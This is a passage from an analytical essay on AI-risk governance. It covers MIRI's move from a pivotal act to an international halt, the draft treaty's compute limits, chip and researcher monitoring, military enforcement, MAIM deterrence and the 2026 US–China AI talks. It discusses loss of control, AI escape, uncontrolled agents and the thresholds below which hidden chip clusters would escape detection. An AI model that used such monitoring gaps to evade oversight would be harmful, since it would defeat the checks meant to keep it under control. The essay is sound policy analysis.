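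Soares hopes to avoid the dilemma by ending the acute danger without deciding anything else. But even a simple ban on dangerous AI has to last. The danger can return if future majorities can repeal the ban, and if they can't, the people who imposed it have made at least one permanent decision. A ban on one technology still settles much less than a complete moral code would, so people can choose an option between making nothing permanent and making everything permanent.

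How much risk to accept depends on how likely today's values are to be badly wrong. Suppose a permanent regime would remove all danger from AI but had a 10 percent chance of locking in a terrible mistake. An open future would be about as good if its total risk were also 10 percent. A yearly risk that began at 1 percent and fell by a tenth every year would add up to roughly that total. A constant yearly risk, however small, would eventually exceed 10 percent, so this argument can justify accepting a danger only if that danger keeps shrinking.

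An open future also leaves people free to do terrible things. One reader of Soares's essay supported keeping the future open but found this very hard to reconcile with preventing suffering, because a free civilisation might be free to torture. Forbidding torture for ever would lock in a value, though one that most people would gladly accept. Soares's guardians would have to decide for everyone whether to make such exceptions before they gave up power.

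## An international halt as a decisive act by states

A treaty that halted frontier AI development everywhere would be a decisive step that needs no superhuman AI. Governments would take it openly instead of leaving it to a company with a secret lead. MIRI, where Yudkowsky developed the idea of a pivotal act, now puts most of its remaining hope in such a treaty. This is a large change from 2021, when Yudkowsky knew of nothing people could do to end the danger without superhuman AI, and from 2022, when his *AGI Ruin* still assigned the decisive step to a developer with an aligned system.

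### How MIRI came to look to governments

MIRI (2017) set out its older plan in a fundraising appeal. It expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period, so it wanted a careful project to build a limited, aligned AGI to end that period. The project would need trustworthy leaders, tight security and enough of a lead to spend a long time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

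The plan also needed progress on alignment, which did not come. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The public, however, was more receptive than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and many readers who knew little about AI reacted sensibly. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The US Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

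In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI ranked policy and public communication above research. It thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to do so. Within months, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

Governments could have restricted AI chips unaided in 2021 too, so MIRI had not discovered a new act. MIRI had thought it hopeless to expect them to do so, but that judgement was out of date within two years. Judgements about what governments will do can go out of date much faster than judgements about what is physically possible.

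Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, expected more from technical work on safety standards and from influencing decision-makers in the laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter thought MIRI had given up on alignment too early, because only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach. To outsiders, physics would have looked stuck during the decades physicists spent looking for the ether, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. A defender of MIRI conceded that the case for government intervention would be much weaker without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. The case for a halt therefore depends on the same pessimism about alignment as the case for the old pivotal act.

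*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four courses the world could take. The United States could race to build superintelligence and use it to control everyone else's AI. Governments could leave most decisions to the companies. Rival states could hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Or countries could together build an "off switch" and probably use it to impose a long halt. MIRI's *Summary* of the work rejects all but the last. It objects to the American project because the AI would end up with the power even if the United States won the race. The same objection applies to much of MIRI's own former plan.

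The off switch consists of the laws, institutions and equipment that governments would need to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere and to check that they had stopped. Countries could build it without agreeing that a halt is necessary, since a government worried only about terrorism would also want to be able to shut down a dangerous system. An AI disaster might then persuade them to pause briefly, and they could use the pause to negotiate a lasting moratorium. MIRI would rather not wait for a disaster, because the first one might be fatal.

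### The limits on training

Two months after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team begins with the book's claim and argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

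The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. Scher and colleagues chose this measure because anyone can count operations. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Operations used in training | What the draft agreement would require |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Nothing |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance approval, monitoring, and only methods on an approved list |
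| More than 10^24 | A ban |
| More than 10^23 on further training of an existing model | A ban |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the agreement would have forbidden it. Between 50 and 100 existing models were over the limit. People could keep using these, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but they could not improve them much. For a training run in the middle range, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve it in writing. The rules allow exceptions for technologies such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

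More efficient training would weaken these limits over time. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about four years a run of 10^22 operations would produce what a run of 10^24 produces today, without needing approval. If the factor were six, this would take about two and a half years.

The agreement therefore restricts research as well. For a halt of several decades, this matters at least as much as counting chips. The agreement would forbid work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on spreading a training run over many small sites, and on designing better AI chips. If these rules slowed the yearly improvement to 20 percent, the hundredfold margin between the two main thresholds would last 25 years.

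Governments could also lower the limits as algorithms improve. The draft lets the head of the agreement's technical body do this immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China support it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an international agency a similar power. But if the limits keep falling, they will eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys technical ways to verify such agreements but leaves consumer chips to later research.

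### Watching researchers and finding chips

Research is the harder of the two to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum abroad. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and just a few of them might be enough to develop a new approach.

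Small projects are the problem because they are less likely to be exposed. If, for illustration, each member of a secret project has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 staff has a 63 percent chance of exposure within the year, compared with 5 percent for a project with ten staff. One discovery by such a small group could use up much of the safety margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the Transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

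Secrecy rules of this kind have some precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. An AI research ban would cover far more people and a subject they already discuss in public.

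Chips are easier to find than ideas, so each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Owners would keep their chips and could continue renting out existing models.

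Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden chips could complete a forbidden training run of 10^24 operations in 12 days. In a year they could perform about 3 × 10^25, ten times what DeepSeek-V3's training needed. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $31 million, which a state could easily afford. Nobody knows whether a model of that size could be dangerous, but satellites alone could not rule out that someone was building one. Investigators would also need sales records, customs data and informants.

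Governments would find new chips easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, one Dutch company makes the machines for printing them, and two or three firms dominate the memory they use. Taiwan's disputed status complicates a treaty with China, but international inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under a special arrangement with the United States. A bigger difficulty is that China is developing its own chip industry. The longer governments wait, the more factories and unrecorded chips there will be.

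After finding a chip, inspectors would still need to determine what it was doing. They could measure a site's power use, watch the site with tamper-proof cameras or rerun some of its declared work to check the results. Training also requires faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would make training hard but still allow people to use AI. Chips that could prove remotely what they were computing might take another two to five years to develop. If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the agreement would require the owner to switch them off.

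All this assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that those models could substantially advance AI research by themselves. If they could, a developer might use permitted chips and an old model to invent the algorithms that the treaty is meant to prevent. In 2026, METR found that AI had probably sped up Anthropic's research, which makes the assumption much more doubtful. A halt agreed now would probably have to restrict the use of some existing models as well as the training of new ones, and Scher and colleagues expect checks on use to be more invasive.

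### When a country refuses

Only countries that join would get access to AI chips. Under the draft, members would first respond to countries that cheat or refuse to join with diplomacy, trade sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, a member may use cyberattacks to sabotage the offending AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A country may leave with a year's notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Members may still attack it if it then tries to build superintelligence.

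These rules work best against smaller states. According to Scher and colleagues, an American pause alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause with China perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. The two countries could together put great pressure on that third party, but they have much less power over each other. A surprise inspection needs the consent of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and, in the end, on its weapons.

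The draft also reintroduces the unilateralist's curse. A member may decide alone to launch an attack, which the council reviews afterwards. With dozens of members, the government most inclined to see a threat could start a war over a compliant data centre. Requiring approval in advance would reduce this danger, but it would also let either of the two main powers protect a cheat.

The nuclear precedents are mixed. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but North Korea withdrew from it and built a bomb despite sanctions. A cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions. Israel and the United States still bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspections and attacks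 seem able to delay a determined state for years. That is a fair success for nuclear weapons, because the world can survive one more nuclear power, but MIRI's argument requires that a halt on AI development never fail.

### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how states might hold each other back without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's work on superintelligence. They consider a state whose rival is getting close to superintelligence. The state's survival is in danger if the rival loses control of the AI, and also if the rival keeps control, because the rival will then have overwhelming power. The state therefore has a reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

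Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects this, none gains by bidding for dominance. The argument also counts against a pivotal act by a single country. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that an American crash programme would typically lead to extreme escalation, because other powers would not wait to see how the United States used its lead.

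*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers this kind of deterrence to a race because both sides would slow down. But it warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a problem for gradual steering. When Anthropic moves sensitive training to isolated computers, it makes theft and escape less likely, but it also makes sabotage harder for a foreign government that fears what the company is building.

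MIRI is also doubtful because each state would have to notice a dangerous project and stop it before it became too strong, and because an attack could start a war. It worries that states might tolerate ordinary commercial development because it wouldn't look like a bid for power, even though a company could still lose control of what it had built.

False alarms would be a serious problem too. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of running a forbidden project in any year. A state's spies detect 90 percent of projects, but they also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without a project. Slightly more than half of all alarms would then be false. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 0.5 percent, only about one alarm in ten would be false. Deterrence is therefore much safer with the inspections that a treaty would provide. A treaty also depends on deterrence, and Scher and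 colleagues want chips gathered in known places partly so that other countries can disable them quickly.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent to a halt matters most, began formal talks on 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House announced a "US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". It also announced a separate channel for the two countries to contact each other about serious AI incidents.

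The announcement set no date for opening the channel and did not explain what information the countries would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) notes that the announcement also did not name the agencies that would run the channel or the incidents that would justify using it. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as subjects of discussion.

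Experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described what the channel still lacked. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning, and to employ technical staff for the purpose. An agent that broke into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. A government can't warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of, and the Hugging Face attack went on for days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents.

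Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might be close to the most the United States and China could achieve together. The United States wants to keep its lead in AI, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has an obvious reason to stop where it is. MIRI would answer that a lead is worthless if superintelligence kills the winner, but that argument would persuade only leaders who believe superintelligence is that dangerous.

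Bessent gave somewhat more detail on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". But HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences.

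Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies on 18 and 19 November. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such a rule would be valuable because commanders under pressure might otherwise defer to a machine, but VOA found that no written statement from the talks included it. The understanding also concerns how armies use AI, so it would not stop anyone from building a more powerful system.

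The terms that either side had made public by late November did not limit training or computing power, provide for inspections, or penalise a country that ignored them. Neither government said it wanted to slow down. China stressed that advanced systems should remain under human control, which is compatible with building them quickly. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle superintelligence, though he added that people had to watch it and be careful. His government also allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China under licence. Each sale adds to the stock that future inspectors would have to find, unless the two countries start recording where the chips go.

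This is a small start compared with MIRI's own proposal. Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which countries might reach a halt. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders promise not to use AI for certain purposes and begin to track chips. In the second, they open secure channels, tell each other each year about their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the ban and test ways to verify it, and in the fourth they put it into force. The last two stages are for solving the remaining problems and then building superintelligence safely. By November the leaders had made part of the first-stage promise and planned one of the second-stage channels, but they had not agreed to disclose any training runs.

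### A pivotal act that many governments would have to build

Under Arbital's strict definition, a halt would count as a pivotal act only if it came with a plan for using the time. MIRI has outlined such a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first enhance human intelligence or copy brains into computers. Soares adds that officials could more easily judge whether these methods had worked than whether an AI was safe. A halt that lasted until this plan succeeded would end the acute risk period.

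The length of the plan therefore matters as much as the strictness of the halt. If the halt had a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 40 percent chance of lasting thirty. Enhancement that worked only on embryos would need the halt to last closer to thirty years.

Countries would reach a halt in a way that looks much more like gradual steering. Legislators, chip makers, inspectors and diplomats would have to contribute over years, and many early steps would be useful even if the halt never came. Critch would call this a pivotal process. It also meets much of his demand that outsiders, not AGI developers, hold the means of shutting down hardware. He might still worry about the military strikes, although a public rule on what every government must not build should cause less panic than a company's secret plan.

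A halt thus separates the question of how large a change the world needs from the question of how many people must bring it about, which the contrast between pivotal acts and gradual steering tends to merge. Yudkowsky can be right that only a very large change will do, while Critch is right that no single developer should make it. They would still disagree about whether a partial success is worth much. Duleba wrote that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown would prevent destruction. But by Scher and colleagues' own estimates, an American pause might gain months and a joint pause with China perhaps years. Either could be valuable if researchers used the time well.

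Countries that work gradually toward a halt also face a deadline. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the first START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will fall by a factor of almost 20,000 in nine years. A limit that is now 10^24 operations would then have to be about 5 × 10^19 to prevent the same systems, and 16 H100s can perform that many operations in less than an hour. Countries that want to keep the option of a halt would have to start keeping records of chips and restricting the most dangerous research long before they agreed to stop.
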